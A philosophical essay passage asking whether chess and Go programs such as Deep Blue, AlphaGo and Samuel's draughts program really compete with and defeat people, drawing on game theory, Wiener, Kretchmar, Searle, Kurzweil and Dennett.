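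*Les techniques du combat*, part of the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński's general theory of effective action, defines combat very broadly as any action involving at least two acting subjects in which at least one hinders the other. Kotarbiński is more interested in a stricter case, where the two sides have contrary aims, know that they do, and take each other's actions into account when they plan. One of his examples is a world-famous chess champion who crowded his opponent's pieces into the smallest possible part of the board and kept his own spread out. A chess program does much the same if its evaluation function gives points for room to move.

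Such a program meets the broad definition if it counts as an acting subject. Kotarbiński allows a group to be an acting subject, so he doesn't seem to require a single mind. But the program doesn't fit the stricter case, because it doesn't know that anyone's aims are contrary to its own.

In a passage that Kopelman quotes, Rapoport remarked that nobody can play chess while thinking of the pieces as living souls who have more in common with each other than with the players. The pieces look like two armies, but the conflict is between the people who move them. A sceptic could say that AlphaGo was more like one of the stones than like Lee, because it had a part in somebody else's conflict. Unlike a stone, AlphaGo selected moves, but selecting moves doesn't give a thing interests. If conflict requires interests, the sceptic is right that AlphaGo was not a party to one.

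### What a game requires

In mathematics, a game needs only players, strategies and payoffs. A *strategy* is a plan that gives a move for every situation the player might face. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. If a win in chess counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so chess is a *zero-sum* game.

In *Leading Edges of Peace Research* (Fischer, Rapoport and Sharp, 1997), Rapoport describes game theory as an extension of decision theory to situations with more than one decision maker, whose interests generally differ. The mathematics represents those interests only as payoffs, and the calculation is the same whether a payoff stands for something a person wants or for a program's fixed objective. AlphaGo and Lee can therefore both be players in this sense, and neither needs the lusory attitude.

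A game played by the ordinary rules of chess can be a quite different game mathematically, depending on what the players want. When a father secretly lets his daughter checkmate him, the rules give her a win and him a loss. But if the payoffs represent what they want, her win is the best outcome for both, so their interests don't conflict. Two grandmasters who each need only a draw to qualify for a tournament also have a common interest, and they may agree to a draw after a few moves. Deep Blue's search made no allowance for common interests, because it counted every gain for Kasparov as an equal loss. In that respect, it worked against him more consistently than some people work against each other.

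Rapoport thought that zero-sum games appealed to military planners because of the maximin principle, also called minimax. It suits worst-case thinking, in which the adversary aims to do the most harm to the other side rather than the most good to himself. He says that 14 of 17 papers at a NATO-sponsored conference in the 1960s dealt with two-player zero-sum games.

In business, helping oneself and harming a rival can require different actions. A baker might charge £3 a loaf to make as much money as possible, but sell at a loss to ruin the shop across the road. In a zero-sum game the two aims are the same, because each player's payoff is the other's with the sign changed. A program that maximises its own result against Kasparov therefore has the same best moves as one that minimises his. Kasparov could not have told from the moves whether Deep Blue bore him any ill will, and its lack of ill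 will did not make them easier to answer.

### What an optimisation requires

An optimisation needs one chooser, an objective, and an environment that determines the outcome of each choice. The environment may be unpredictable, but it is not described as having an objective. Rapoport's book approaches game theory through optimisation, with a chapter on gambling theory, which he calls the forerunner of game theory, followed by one called "Enter the Foe". A gambler who bets on dice is choosing against nature, because the dice fall with the same probabilities whatever he bets on.

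An environment can also contain an opponent. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, which they made part of the program's environment. KataGo still chose moves that would make the program lose if KataGo's estimates were right.

The claim that AlphaGo was only optimising is weaker evidence against a contest than it sounds. It describes AlphaGo as a chooser and Lee as part of its environment, but leaves out whether anything in that environment works against the chooser, so it can't show that nothing does. One could equally describe Lee as a chooser whose environment included AlphaGo. One could also describe each of two human players this way, and nobody would infer that they weren't opponents.

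### Guessing which hand holds a coin

A game much simpler than chess shows how much this omission can matter. In each of many rounds, a device with two metal hands hides a coin in one of them, and Anna, the beginner who lost to three versions of Black, guesses which.

The first device puts the coin in its left hand 70 per cent of the time, at random, whatever Anna does. If she always guesses left, she wins 70 per cent of the time, and no other way of guessing does better. The second device places the coin to minimise her wins. It has no information about her next guess, but it has a record of how often she guesses left. If she guesses left 60 per cent of the time, it always puts the coin in its right hand, and she wins only 40 per cent of the time.

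| How often Anna guesses left | Wins against the first device | Wins against the second device |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 70% | 0% |
| 60% of the time | 54% | 40% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| Never | 30% | 0% |

If Anna guesses left with probability *p*, and the coin is there with probability *q*, she wins with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

When *p* is one half, this equals one half whatever *q* is. For any other *p*, the second device can reduce it to *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. The most she can guarantee is therefore one half, which she gets by tossing a fair coin to choose each guess.

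Anna does worse if she mistakes one device for the other. If she protects herself against the first device by tossing a coin, she wins 50 per cent of the time instead of a possible 70. If she treats the second device like the first and always guesses left, she never wins.

The second device doesn't need an intention to do this. It could be a counter that records how often Anna has guessed each hand and a lever that puts the coin in the hand she has guessed less often, or in the left hand if the numbers are equal. If Anna works out this rule, she can predict where the coin will be and win every round. An engineer could add a second counter that detects this and reverses the lever, and the device would still have no intentions.

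### Wiener's two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) used two devils to illustrate the difference between these kinds of difficulty. The *Manichaean* devil is named after an ancient religion in which good and evil are two powers at war, and the *Augustinian* devil is named after St Augustine, who thought evil was only an absence of good. Wiener asked which of them a scientist faces when she tries to find order in the world.

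Wiener introduces the devils in the chapter *Progress and Entropy*. He describes the Manichaean devil as an opponent determined to win by any trick. It bluffs, keeps its policy secret, and changes the policy if anyone starts to discover it. The Augustinian devil may be very hard to understand, but once someone understands it, it doesn't change its policy to confuse them further. Wiener thought that nature is like the Augustinian devil. A physicist who solves one problem may find another behind it, but nobody put it there to frustrate her.

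The two devils call for different habits. Wiener says that a physicist can take as long as she likes over her experiments, because nature won't discover her methods and take countermeasures. Her success depends on her best moments, whereas a chess player's depends more on his worst, because an alert adversary can turn a single mistake into a loss. Wiener admitted that carelessness at critical moments hurt his chess but not his science.

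He also warned scientists against treating nature as malicious just to be safe, because they would waste effort guarding against tricks that nobody will play. Anna's coin-tossing against the first device is a small example of such waste, and it leaves her 20 percentage points worse off.

Deep Blue doesn't fit either devil very well. A player who faced it had to play as Wiener's chess player does, because it could punish any mistake that its search detected. But it had no policy of keeping its methods secret, and it would not have changed them in response to Kasparov working them out. Similarly, a fixed copy of KataGo kept losing to the same cyclic attack however many times people used it. Wiener's Manichaean devil responds to its opponent's moves and also changes its methods when its opponent works them out. During play, these programs only responded to moves, which was enough to make a careless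 move dangerous.

Wiener noticed that people find it hard to keep believing in the Augustinian devil. In *Paradise Lost*, he says, Milton had to give Satan at least an imagined chance of winning, or the battle with heaven would have been no more interesting than professional wrestling. People readily mistake a difficulty for an enemy. A player's strong sense that a machine is out to get him is therefore poor evidence that it opposes him, and how the machine responds is better evidence.

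### Opposition without intention

The coin devices suggest an account of opposition in terms of what a thing does. A thing opposes someone if it meets two conditions:

- It responds to her choices, so that if she had chosen differently, it would have behaved differently.
- It responds in ways that lower her chances, and it does so because they lower her chances.

The "because" in the second condition is important, but it doesn't have to refer to a reason the thing has. Deep Blue's moves lowered Kasparov's chances because it compared moves by their scores. The counter and lever lower Anna's chances because an engineer arranged them to. In both cases, if what counts as success for the person changed, the behaviour would change too, once somebody had changed the objective or rebuilt the device to suit. If Anna had to name the empty hand to win, the engineer would reverse the lever. The first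 device would have no connection with her success under either rule.

A mountain fails the second condition. It can respond to a climber, as when her weight on loose snow starts an avalanche that sweeps her off the slope. But the snow would have moved in the same way if that had carried her towards the hut she was trying to reach. Its effect on her chances does not help explain why it moved as it did.

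A table of perfect chess moves meets both conditions. Its reply depends on Anna's move, and the second condition doesn't require the comparisons that selected the reply to happen at any particular time. The opponent, if there is one, is the table together with something that looks up its replies and makes the moves, since an unused table opposes nobody.

Bacteria are a harder case. When a patient takes an antibiotic, a few bacteria may already have a mutation that protects them. They survive and multiply while the others die, so the population becomes resistant even though no single bacterium adapts to the drug. A different drug would have favoured different mutations, which satisfies the first condition. Wiener wrote that germs can mutate in ways that at least appear to be a deliberate attempt to undo medical progress, and he allowed that living nature might not play as fair as physics does.

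The second condition is also satisfied, at least for the drug. Resistant bacteria spread because they survive the drug, and their survival is the drug's failure, much as one chess player's win is the other's loss. They are the doctor's opponents only while she is trying to kill them, and they don't oppose the patient in the same way. A mutation that made them both resistant and harmless could spread just as well, and the patient would recover.

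The best possible coin device is a harder case for the account than any of these. If Anna might work out any pattern in its behaviour, the safest policy for the device is to pick a hand at random, with equal chances. It then doesn't respond to her guesses, so it fails the first condition. Yet no device can do more to limit what a clever guesser wins. A machine that picks hands at random for no purpose would behave in the same way.

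The two would behave differently if a correct guess of left paid £2 and a correct guess of right paid £1. The purposeless machine would still use each hand half the time, so Anna could make £1 a round on average by always guessing left. A device whose objective is to limit her winnings would put the coin in its left hand only a third of the time, which would hold her average to about 67p a round whatever she guessed. So the first condition is probably too narrow, and should also cover something that responds to the choices open to her and their payoffs. This makes little difference for chess and Go, where programs respond to the moves people actually make.

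### Things nobody competes with

An obvious objection is that the account counts far too many things as opponents. If someone opens a window to cool her bedroom, the thermostat detects the drop in temperature and turns up the heating. It responds to her choice in a way that makes her fail, and it does so because its objective is to keep the room warm. The account therefore counts the thermostat as her opponent, but nobody would say that she was competing with it, or that it defeated her when she gave up.

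A defender can accept that the thermostat opposes her but deny that opposition is enough for competing. Competing also requires a game in the ordinary sense, with rules that give one side a win and the other a loss. Chess has such rules, but the bedroom and the hospital don't. Bob's tax software can win in computability logic but doesn't oppose him, and the lottery that checkmated Anna had rules and a result but didn't oppose her. Of these examples, only the chess programs both oppose a person and play a game in the ordinary sense.

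Someone could challenge this reply by adding rules to the bedroom example. Suppose the sleeper gets a point if the room is below 18 degrees at midnight, and the thermostat gets one otherwise. After a week, the thermostat leads by six points to one. It still sounds like a joke to say that the thermostat has defeated her, and a sceptic can claim that this is because it doesn't intend to win. But it may sound like a joke because the thermostat can do so little. It has one response, and she could switch it off at the wall. People who lose to a fairground machine at noughts and crosses say quite naturally that the machine beat them, though it has no more intentions than the thermostat. Still, the example shows that rules and opposition don't always make talk of defeat sound natural, which is a problem for the account.

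### Tests and contests

The philosopher of sport Scott Kretchmar would describe the thermostat as giving the sleeper a test. In *From test to contest* (1975), he uses *test* to mean a task that someone might or might not manage. A climber who gets halfway up a mountain on her first attempt and three quarters of the way on her second has failed twice, and she can know this without having a rival. If she is certain to reach the top, climbing the mountain is not a test, although climbing it in four hours might be. If only the last half mile is easy, the test ends half a mile below the summit.

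For Kretchmar, a *contest* requires two parties who face the same kind of test and are each committed to doing better than the other. He points out that the word comes from Latin words for bearing witness together. People in a contest watch each other and adjust their pace and strategy. If one of them is there only for the exercise or the fresh air, there is no contest, even if the other thinks there is. In *Why a Focus on Sporting Tests Would Reveal an Alternate Story*, Kretchmar (2019) returns to the distinction between tests and contests and suggests that a history of sporting tests might use hunting as its model, whereas historians of contests have used war.

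Kretchmar also mentions the tennis champion Billie Jean King, who said that she sometimes became so absorbed in the ball, which never crosses the net in the same way twice, that she stopped thinking of her opponent as a rival. The opponent was then giving her a very rich test. AlphaGo gave Lee such a test too, but it was not committed to doing better than he did, so by Kretchmar's definition they had no contest. Each of the five games was instead a test for Lee, and he passed one of them.

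This supports the sceptic well, particularly because Kretchmar was writing about human athletes and had no reason to take sides about machines. But his definition gives odd results for people too. A woman who plays tennis only for the exercise might beat a very determined opponent without losing a game. His definition implies that there was no contest, yet most people would say that she beat her opponent.

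The definition works best for sports in which people face a test side by side. Two sprinters in separate lanes may run exactly as they would alone, and they are probably racing because both intend to finish first. If one of them doesn't, little else connects the two runs. This may be why it is so tempting to compare AlphaGo to a crane. A crane and a weightlifter also work side by side, and if the crane doesn't intend to win, nothing else seems to make them competitors.

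In chess and Go, each player's moves create problems for the other, which connects the two. The mutual commitment Kretchmar describes may well be what turns two separate performances into a contest. It is less clear that a contest requires it when each player is already reducing the other's chances of winning.

### Which steps the descriptions support

Describing a match as a conflict helps the sceptic most with step 1, that defeating someone means competing with them and winning. People can lose in many ways, but "defeat" suggests the end of a struggle. The mathematical description of a game, if anything, counts against this step, because it assigns a loss to a player without referring to a struggle.

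Step 2, that competing requires an intention to win, also comes from the conflict description, but only from its stricter forms, such as Kotarbiński's case of two sides who know that their aims are contrary. Neither his broad definition nor Rapoport's definition of a fight requires such an intention. The sceptic needs a reason to prefer the stricter forms other than that machines fail to meet them. Kretchmar gives such a reason for races and weightlifting, where opposition plays little part.

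The optimisation description fits step 3, that a program with a fixed objective intends nothing. An engineer can explain every move AlphaGo made by its networks, its search and its objective, without mentioning an intention. This makes the step plausible but doesn't prove it, because a neuroscientist might one day explain Lee's moves without mentioning an intention either, and that wouldn't show that he had none. The description also leaves open whether AlphaGo's objective amounts to a goal of its own.

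Even if step 3 is true, the coin game makes step 2 hard to defend for games like chess. If a person who badly wanted Anna to lose replaced the second device and followed the same policy, she would still win 40 per cent of the time by guessing left in 60 per cent of rounds, and she would still need to toss a coin to guarantee 50 per cent. The person adds an intention to win but doesn't change how often Anna wins or how she ought to play. A sceptic who says the competition began only when the person sat down has to explain what Anna was doing earlier, when she was already trying to outguess a device that made her lose.

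## Whether the real opponents are the people who built the machine

A sceptic can answer that Anna's opponent in the coin game was the engineer who built the device. The engineer wanted her to lose and arranged the counter and lever for that purpose, so somebody did intend to win. If the same is true of chess, the sceptic can accept the whole argument that no program has defeated a person and still say that somebody defeated Kasparov. This would also remove an awkward consequence for the match in Seoul, because Lee's win in the fourth game would be a win over the people at DeepMind, who intended to beat him.

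### Searle's Chess Room

The philosopher John Searle claimed that the real opponents were the people who built Deep Blue. He made the claim in *I Married a Computer*, an essay that The New York Review of Books published in April 1999. He was reviewing *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted conscious computers.

Searle first compares what went on inside the two players. Kasparov was consciously studying the position and planning, and probably had stray thoughts about earlier matches and what defeat would mean. Nothing like this happened in Deep Blue. Its programmers used symbols to represent pieces and moves, but the symbols meant nothing to the machine and could equally have stood for dance steps.

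Searle supports this with his Chess Room Argument. A man who does not know how to play chess is locked in a room. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, represent chess positions. He follows a rule book to choose which symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he wins games, and people outside conclude that he understands chess, although he understands nothing about it. Searle infers that if the man doesn't come to understand chess by following the program, no computer does so merely by running it. The argument adapts his better-known Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by the same method.

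Searle then describes how Deep Blue searched and scored positions, and concludes that the real competition was "between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers". He doesn't argue for this separately, and it doesn't follow from the Chess Room. If Deep Blue understood nothing, perhaps Kasparov had no opponent at all, like someone playing patience. Searle needs a further reason to count the engineers as Kasparov's opponents.

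Searle's essay also draws a distinction that creates a problem for his argument. Some features of the world, such as mountains, exist whatever anyone thinks, while *observer-relative* features depend on people's attitudes. He doesn't object to calling a chess machine more intelligent than Kasparov in the observer-relative sense, because it produces better results, but he considers this a metaphor of no psychological interest. He also lists money and football games among the things that depend on conscious people. A dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money, and it doesn't need to understand anything to be used that way. If winning at chess is like being money, which is close to Visser's view of how programs play, then Deep Blue didn't need to understand chess to win.

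Halpern, a critic of the idea that computers think, goes further than Searle in an essay for The American Scholar. He holds that a computer does not play chess, because chess evolved to test human concentration, memory and the ability to sit still for hours. This seems too strong, since a grandmaster who never got tired would have an unfair advantage but would still be playing chess.

### Kurzweil's reply

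Kurzweil answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed that May with a reply from Searle. His main objection is that the man in the room is only the central processing unit, a small part of a larger system. Whatever understanding there is, he argues, belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. He points out that he understands English even though none of his neurons do.

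A blog post, ImperialViolet's *Jon Searle* (2002), makes the same objection with a Chess Room staffed by a thousand people, none of whom needs to understand what the team is doing. It also raises the question of when a child begins to play chess if she plays her first game with the rule book beside her, checking what the rules allow before she moves, much as a computer does. One difference, which seems to favour Searle, is that the child knows she is playing a game against somebody, while the man in the room does not know that he is.

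Searle replied that the man can't get from the symbols to their meaning, and neither can the whole system. Kurzweil's example of neurons shows that a whole can understand something its parts don't, but not that Deep Blue was such a whole. Kurzweil also argued that a good questioner would quickly expose a machine that didn't really understand language. This is of little help with chess, because Kasparov couldn't use his moves to question Deep Blue.

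Kurzweil and Searle's disagreement about understanding does not settle who the opponent was. If Kurzweil is right, the opponent was the system that ran during the game, which did not include the engineers. If Searle is right, that system understood nothing, but whether the engineers were playing in its place remains open.

The answer may depend on who wrote the rule book, and how. Suppose a grandmaster wrote it by choosing a reply to every likely position. A woman who lost to the man in the room could reasonably say that she had lost to the grandmaster, as if they had played by post. Now suppose that the book contains only instructions for doing sums, and that its author can't tell which move they will produce without working through them. The author might have dismissed the winning move as a blunder, so it is much less natural to say that she lost to the author.

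### What Samuel put into his program

People were arguing about this long before Deep Blue. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, started work on a draughts program in the early 1950s, and it began beating him quite early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote its program. He gave the program the rules, "a sense of direction", and an incomplete list of features that people thought might matter, but he did not tell it how much each feature mattered or whether it helped or hurt.

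In *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener explains how such a program can learn. Suppose it scores moves by adding up command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, weighted 9, 4 and 4. Move A gains one unit of command, and move B gains two units of mobility and one piece. A scores 9 and B scores 8 + 4 = 12, so the program plays B. Between games, it looks through its past games for the weights that best separate the wins from the losses. If these are 10, 3 and 2, then A scores 10 and B scores 6 + 2 = 8, so the program now plays A in the same position, even if its programmer had no opinion about either move.

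In his 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". In his view, a draughts program that beats its programmer has escaped the programmer's fully effective control. This is partly because machines work so fast that people may understand what one did only long after it has finished. When a machine learns, its designer also loses track of how it reaches its conclusions and of what Wiener called the "real tactical intentions" of its operations. Wiener compared the designer to a slaveholder who wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but can't have both completely.

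Samuel replied in the same journal that September. He wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that the intentions it seems to show are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* also quotes him as saying that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel made an exception only for malfunctions.

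As a claim about skill, this is hard to reconcile with Samuel's own results. He could not have put in the skill to beat him at draughts, because he didn't have it. Halpern would answer that a computer does whatever people know how to order it to do, as Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 of Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, and that Samuel knew how to order his machine to learn. That is true, but it means that Samuel put in a way of finding good weights, not the weights themselves. In a 1952 paper, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had argued that a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer if it had a source of random variation and a way of selecting the variations that worked, much as natural selection produces good eyes without anyone knowing how to make them.

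Samuel's reply is more convincing as a claim about aims. The program's "sense of direction" came from him, and if he had reversed it, the program would have learned to lose. Wiener may have agreed. In a 1952 paper he had denied that machines had an independent will or purpose. Samuel (1981), commenting on that paper, called its conclusion still valid, although he accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Wiener's 1960 article was mainly about what designers can foresee and control. A machine can escape someone's control without having aims, as a boulder does when somebody pushes it down a hill.

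Samuel added that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. But this omits the possibility that a will is real and still came from somewhere else. People get many of their aims from their parents or from hunger, and the aims are still theirs. Dennett would credit people and programs with goals on much the same basis.

It is also unclear how much Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" belong to the programmer. Suppose a woman asks a greengrocer for whatever is freshest, and he gives her leeks. She gets what she intended, though she never intended to get leeks in particular. In the same way, Samuel intended his program to win, and this may have led to a particular capture on the ninth move, but he didn't intend that capture. The question is whether this general intention is enough to make him the opponent.

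### Did Samuel beat himself?

If the programmer is always the real opponent, then when Samuel lost to his program, he lost to himself. People do sometimes compete with themselves. Someone who puts her biscuits in a box with a time lock every morning is trying to defeat the person she will be in the evening, who may well try to force the lock. But Samuel wasn't divided in this way. He had spent years trying to make the program play well, so he was probably delighted to lose to it.

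Losing to the program also differed from playing both sides of a board. A person who plays both White and Black always knows what each side is planning, but Samuel didn't know what his program would do next. He had made his last decisions for its side before the game began, and some of the program's weights had changed since then.

Wiener approaches this puzzle through the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which the Devil plays a kind of game against God for human souls. The Devil is also God's creature and seems to get all his power from God. He is a fool to play if God knows everything and can do anything, but if the contest is real, God might lose and so is not quite omnipotent. Wiener then asks whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game with his own creature.

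Wiener's example for inventors is Samuel's program. He argues that Samuel should have beaten it easily if he had foreseen all its habits, but for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. Wiener concedes that Samuel was no expert and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice, but insists that "It did win, and it did learn to win". A creator can therefore play a significant game with something he made, provided that he can't work out in advance what it will do. Samuel could not have played such a game against a noughts and crosses program, because he could have known every reply beforehand.

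Wiener's condition is about what the creator knows, so it doesn't require the creature to intend anything. It suggests that when Samuel played his program, the program was a better candidate for his opponent than he was himself. Although he knew his own intentions perfectly well, he couldn't tell from them what the program was going to do and had to find out from its moves.

If the opponent is whoever supplied the machine's skill, the opponents may include people other than its builders. Wiener notes that a program that learns from its games takes part of its playing personality from the people it plays. Some of the skill that beat Samuel may therefore have come from his own good moves as a player, not from his work as a programmer. By the same reasoning, Lee Sedol's opponents in Seoul would include everyone whose games on the KGS server trained AlphaGo's policy network. Most of them presumably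 did not know they were contributing, and a few may have wanted Lee to win.

### The people behind Deep Blue

Searle's claim is much more plausible for the 1997 match. The IBM team wanted to beat Kasparov in particular, and worked on it for years. Grandmasters led by Joel Benjamin prepared the opening book. The match rules also let the team change the program between games, which they did with the grandmasters' help.

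The builders chose some of Deep Blue's moves themselves. In the last game, Deep Blue sacrificed a knight on its eighth move, and Kasparov resigned eleven moves later. The sacrifice came from the opening book, so people had decided on it before the game. For that move, Deep Blue was like the man in the room, following a rule book that a grandmaster had written.

Deep Blue's team did something like what Wiener's Manichaean devil does, hiding its methods and changing them, though the machine itself did neither during a game. Searle mentions that IBM's experts were very secretive about the details of their scoring function. The team's changes between games also meant that Kasparov could not rely on what he had learned in the previous one. Over the nine days of the match, he was therefore up against people who intended to beat him and who responded to what he did. On almost any account of competing,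 they competed with him and won.

It is less clear that the team was Kasparov's real opponent in a single game. Once play had left the opening book, the team could decide whether to accept a draw or resign, but they couldn't choose or veto a move. If they had switched the machine off and continued the game themselves, Kasparov would very probably have beaten them. A defender of Searle can say that any good tool lets people do what they couldn't do without it, as a bow lets an archer hit targets she could never reach by throwing the arrow. But the archer aims every shot herself, while the team did most of the work of directing the machine's play before the game began.

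I think Searle is wrong to assume that Kasparov must have been competing with either the machine or the engineers, but not both. A tennis player facing a well-coached opponent has to deal with the opponent's shots during each point and the coach's plans throughout the match. In the same way, Kasparov could face Deep Blue's search on each move and IBM's preparation over six games.

### Makers who know neither the game nor the loser

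AlphaZero's makers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games, and used one learning method for all three. An engineer could have improved that method without knowing how shogi pieces move.

This is a problem for Searle, who says that the man in the Chess Room understands nothing about chess, even though he wins games by following the rule book. By that standard, the engineer doesn't understand shogi either. He wrote part of the rule book, but he understands the moves it produces no better than the man does. His colleagues who entered the rules know which moves are legal, though they may not know why the good ones are good. If a lack of understanding rules the machine out as an opponent, it should count against some of the engineers too.

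Searle could reply that the engineers at least know they are trying to win at shogi. That seems right, but then his real requirement is an intention to win, not an understanding of how the moves achieve it. He would have to defend the claim that competing requires such an intention, and the Chess Room doesn't support that claim.

Suppose Anna loses on the train to a chess app she downloaded years ago. Its programmers have never heard of her, and the company has closed. Halpern, writing about robots that do harm, argues that responsibility never rests with the robot, even if the programmer is long gone and nobody can identify him. This may be a good rule for blame, since a builder can be to blame for a wall that collapses after his death. But it would be strange to say that a dead programmer won a game of chess this morning.

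The app's developers could be Anna's opponents even though they don't know she exists. A crossword setter tries to outwit people she will never meet, and those people naturally talk about beating her. A bigger problem is that the developers may not have wanted Anna to lose. They may have hoped she would win about half her games, since a customer who always loses will probably delete the app. Yet on its hardest level the app makes the moves that score best against her, so she can learn more about what she is up against from the scoring than from the developers' hopes.

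Searle himself writes that any pocket calculator can beat any mathematician at arithmetic, and he credits the ingenuity of engineers for this. They deserve the credit, but nobody thinks that a mathematician who gets a sum wrong has lost to the engineers who designed the calculator.

### The coach's share

A coach may want a victory more than his pupil does, study her opponent for weeks and choose her opening. If she wins, people praise him but say that she beat her opponent. They would not say that if he had signalled moves to her during the game. That would be cheating, and her opponent could complain of having really played the coach.

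This suggests that the coach stops being the player once the pupil starts choosing the moves. For the moves that Deep Blue found by searching, its team was roughly a coach. The knight sacrifice looks more like a signalled move, because people had picked it. But human players also memorise sacrifices their coaches prepared, and when one of these wins a game, the player still gets credit for the win. So even the sacrifice doesn't clearly make the team Kasparov's opponents in that game.

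A sceptic can object that a pupil adopts her coach's aim. She comes to want the win herself, which is why the victory is hers and not his. A program doesn't adopt an aim in this sense, so the aim remains with its programmers. This difference is a good reason to give programmers a larger share of the credit than coaches get. Deep Blue did nothing to deserve praise, but its makers solved hard problems over many years and knew why they were doing it.

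Who deserves credit for a win is a separate question from who or what the loser played against. When two people play each other, the answer to both is usually the same person, so nobody needs to distinguish the questions. Deep Blue's makers deserve credit for the match, but during a game Kasparov had to answer moves that none of them had chosen. Their achievement is usually described as building a machine that could beat the world champion. Taken literally, this means that the machine did beat him, so a sceptic has to say instead that they built something they could use to beat him.

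## Whether a game-playing program has goals of its own

The sceptic says a program does not adopt goals of its own, but players tend to talk as if it does. A player who thinks the program wants her rook moves the rook to safety, and she is usually right to. Daniel Dennett thought that being predictable in this way was most of what it takes to have beliefs and desires, for people as well as for chess programs.

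### Predicting a move without reading the program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used a chess computer to explain three ways of predicting what something will do. In two of these, the *design stance* and the *physical stance*, a person works from the program or from the state of the circuits. Either should give the right answer, but neither is practical for an opponent in a timed game. To predict one of Deep Blue's moves from its program, Kasparov would have had to score billions of positions by hand.

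The *intentional stance* is much quicker. Someone using it assumes that the computer has a goal (winning) and some information (where the pieces are), and that it will do whatever is most sensible given both. Suppose Anna attacks the program's queen with a pawn. She expects the queen to move unless the program has something better to do, such as giving check, and she is nearly always right. She can make this prediction without knowing anything about computers, as long as she knows how to play chess.

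Dennett calls anything people can usefully predict this way an *intentional system*. Lancaster University's course notes *The Intentional Stance* explain that good chess computers qualify, and that whether they "really" have purposes is not the issue.

The test does exclude some things, such as the lottery that once checkmated Anna. She can't predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, or that it wants anything else. We can also use the stance to correct a wrong guess about someone's aim. If a father is secretly letting his daughter beat him, we will predict his moves badly until we assume that he wants to lose.

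Dennett held that something is an intentional system only relative to someone's strategy for predicting it, so whether a program has goals depends on the predictor. Kasparov had to treat Deep Blue as wanting to win because he had no better way to predict its moves. A being that could run the whole program in its head wouldn't need to, and for that being Deep Blue would apparently have wanted nothing. A sceptic will object that Deep Blue either wanted to win or didn't, however Kasparov predicted its moves. Dennett's defenders can answer that a being who could follow every neuron in Kasparov's brain wouldn't need to credit him with a wish to win either.

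### Brute force in brains

Dennett returned to Deep Blue ten years after the match in his essay *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007). Some people accepted that machines win at chess but denied that they really play it, and he asked what really playing would mean. He argued that the best computer chess is almost indistinguishable from the best human chess, except that computers don't know when to accept a draw. They can't be bored, embarrassed or anxious about losing other players' respect. Agreeing to a draw or resigning, he said, is the one decision in chess that involves life outside the game, where time is short and other things matter more. A programmer can imitate that decision with an arbitrary rule, or people can make it for the machine, as IBM's team did.

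He also pointed out that human players try to intimidate each other, which he compared to covert shoving in football. Intimidation doesn't work on a computer, so anyone who beats one has won fairly.

When people objected that Deep Blue only used brute force, Dennett replied that Kasparov's brain may do the same, since as far as anyone knows it is an enormous parallel search engine that is very good at ignoring unpromising lines. He argued that saying Kasparov used insight only means that Kasparov doesn't know how the good moves came to him. Deep Blue's designers did much of its work in advance, but players, coaches and books had done that for Kasparov too. Dennett conceded that the two searches must have looked very different, because Kasparov could skip huge parts of the game tree that Deep Blue had to search one by one. He still claimed there was no evidence at all that their methods were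 so very different. That seems too strong, since the difference he had just conceded is some evidence.

McDermott had made a similar case within days of the match. He thought critics of Deep Blue's "blind" search assumed that intelligent behaviour can only come from intelligent steps. Suppose grandmasters work mainly by comparing the position with 10,000 others they have studied. People call this insight because the right one just occurs to the grandmaster, but they would call a computer blind for doing the same thing because they could see it go through all 10,000. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into parts that aren't intelligent. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. But he called Deep Blue only a "little bit" intelligent, because it couldn't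 recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

Much of McDermott's argument about intelligence also applies to goals. The sceptic can't establish step 3, that a program with a fixed objective has no intentions, just by pointing out that none of Deep Blue's individual calculations involved a desire.

The aeroplane comparison doesn't show that step 3 is false, though. Aeroplanes stay in the air without flapping, and a program may likewise produce moves that beat people without wanting to win. But the sceptic thinks that wanting to win is part of what competing is, as being off the ground is part of flying.

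### Nothing at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that computers "don't give a damn", and that this is a more basic lack than a lack of insight. According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, he believed that a computer has no sense of self, and so no sense that anything has diminished or enlarged it. Guilt, shame and embarrassment were his examples of what computers lack. Haugeland was mainly thinking about language. He argued that a translator has to understand embarrassment to translate a story about an embarrassing moment, and that only a being with a self that embarrassment can threaten is able to understand it.

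Dennett and Haugeland list almost the same feelings that computers lack, but they disagree about how much the lack matters.

In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland explained how his view differed from Searle's. Searle argued that even a program that worked perfectly would understand nothing, while Haugeland tried to explain why the language programs he was discussing didn't work. If Haugeland was right, a machine that cares about nothing should fail at some things that people can do, but Deep Blue didn't fail at chess. Language models now translate embarrassing stories quite well, which counts against his explanation even for language, the area he chose, though it doesn't show that they care about anything.

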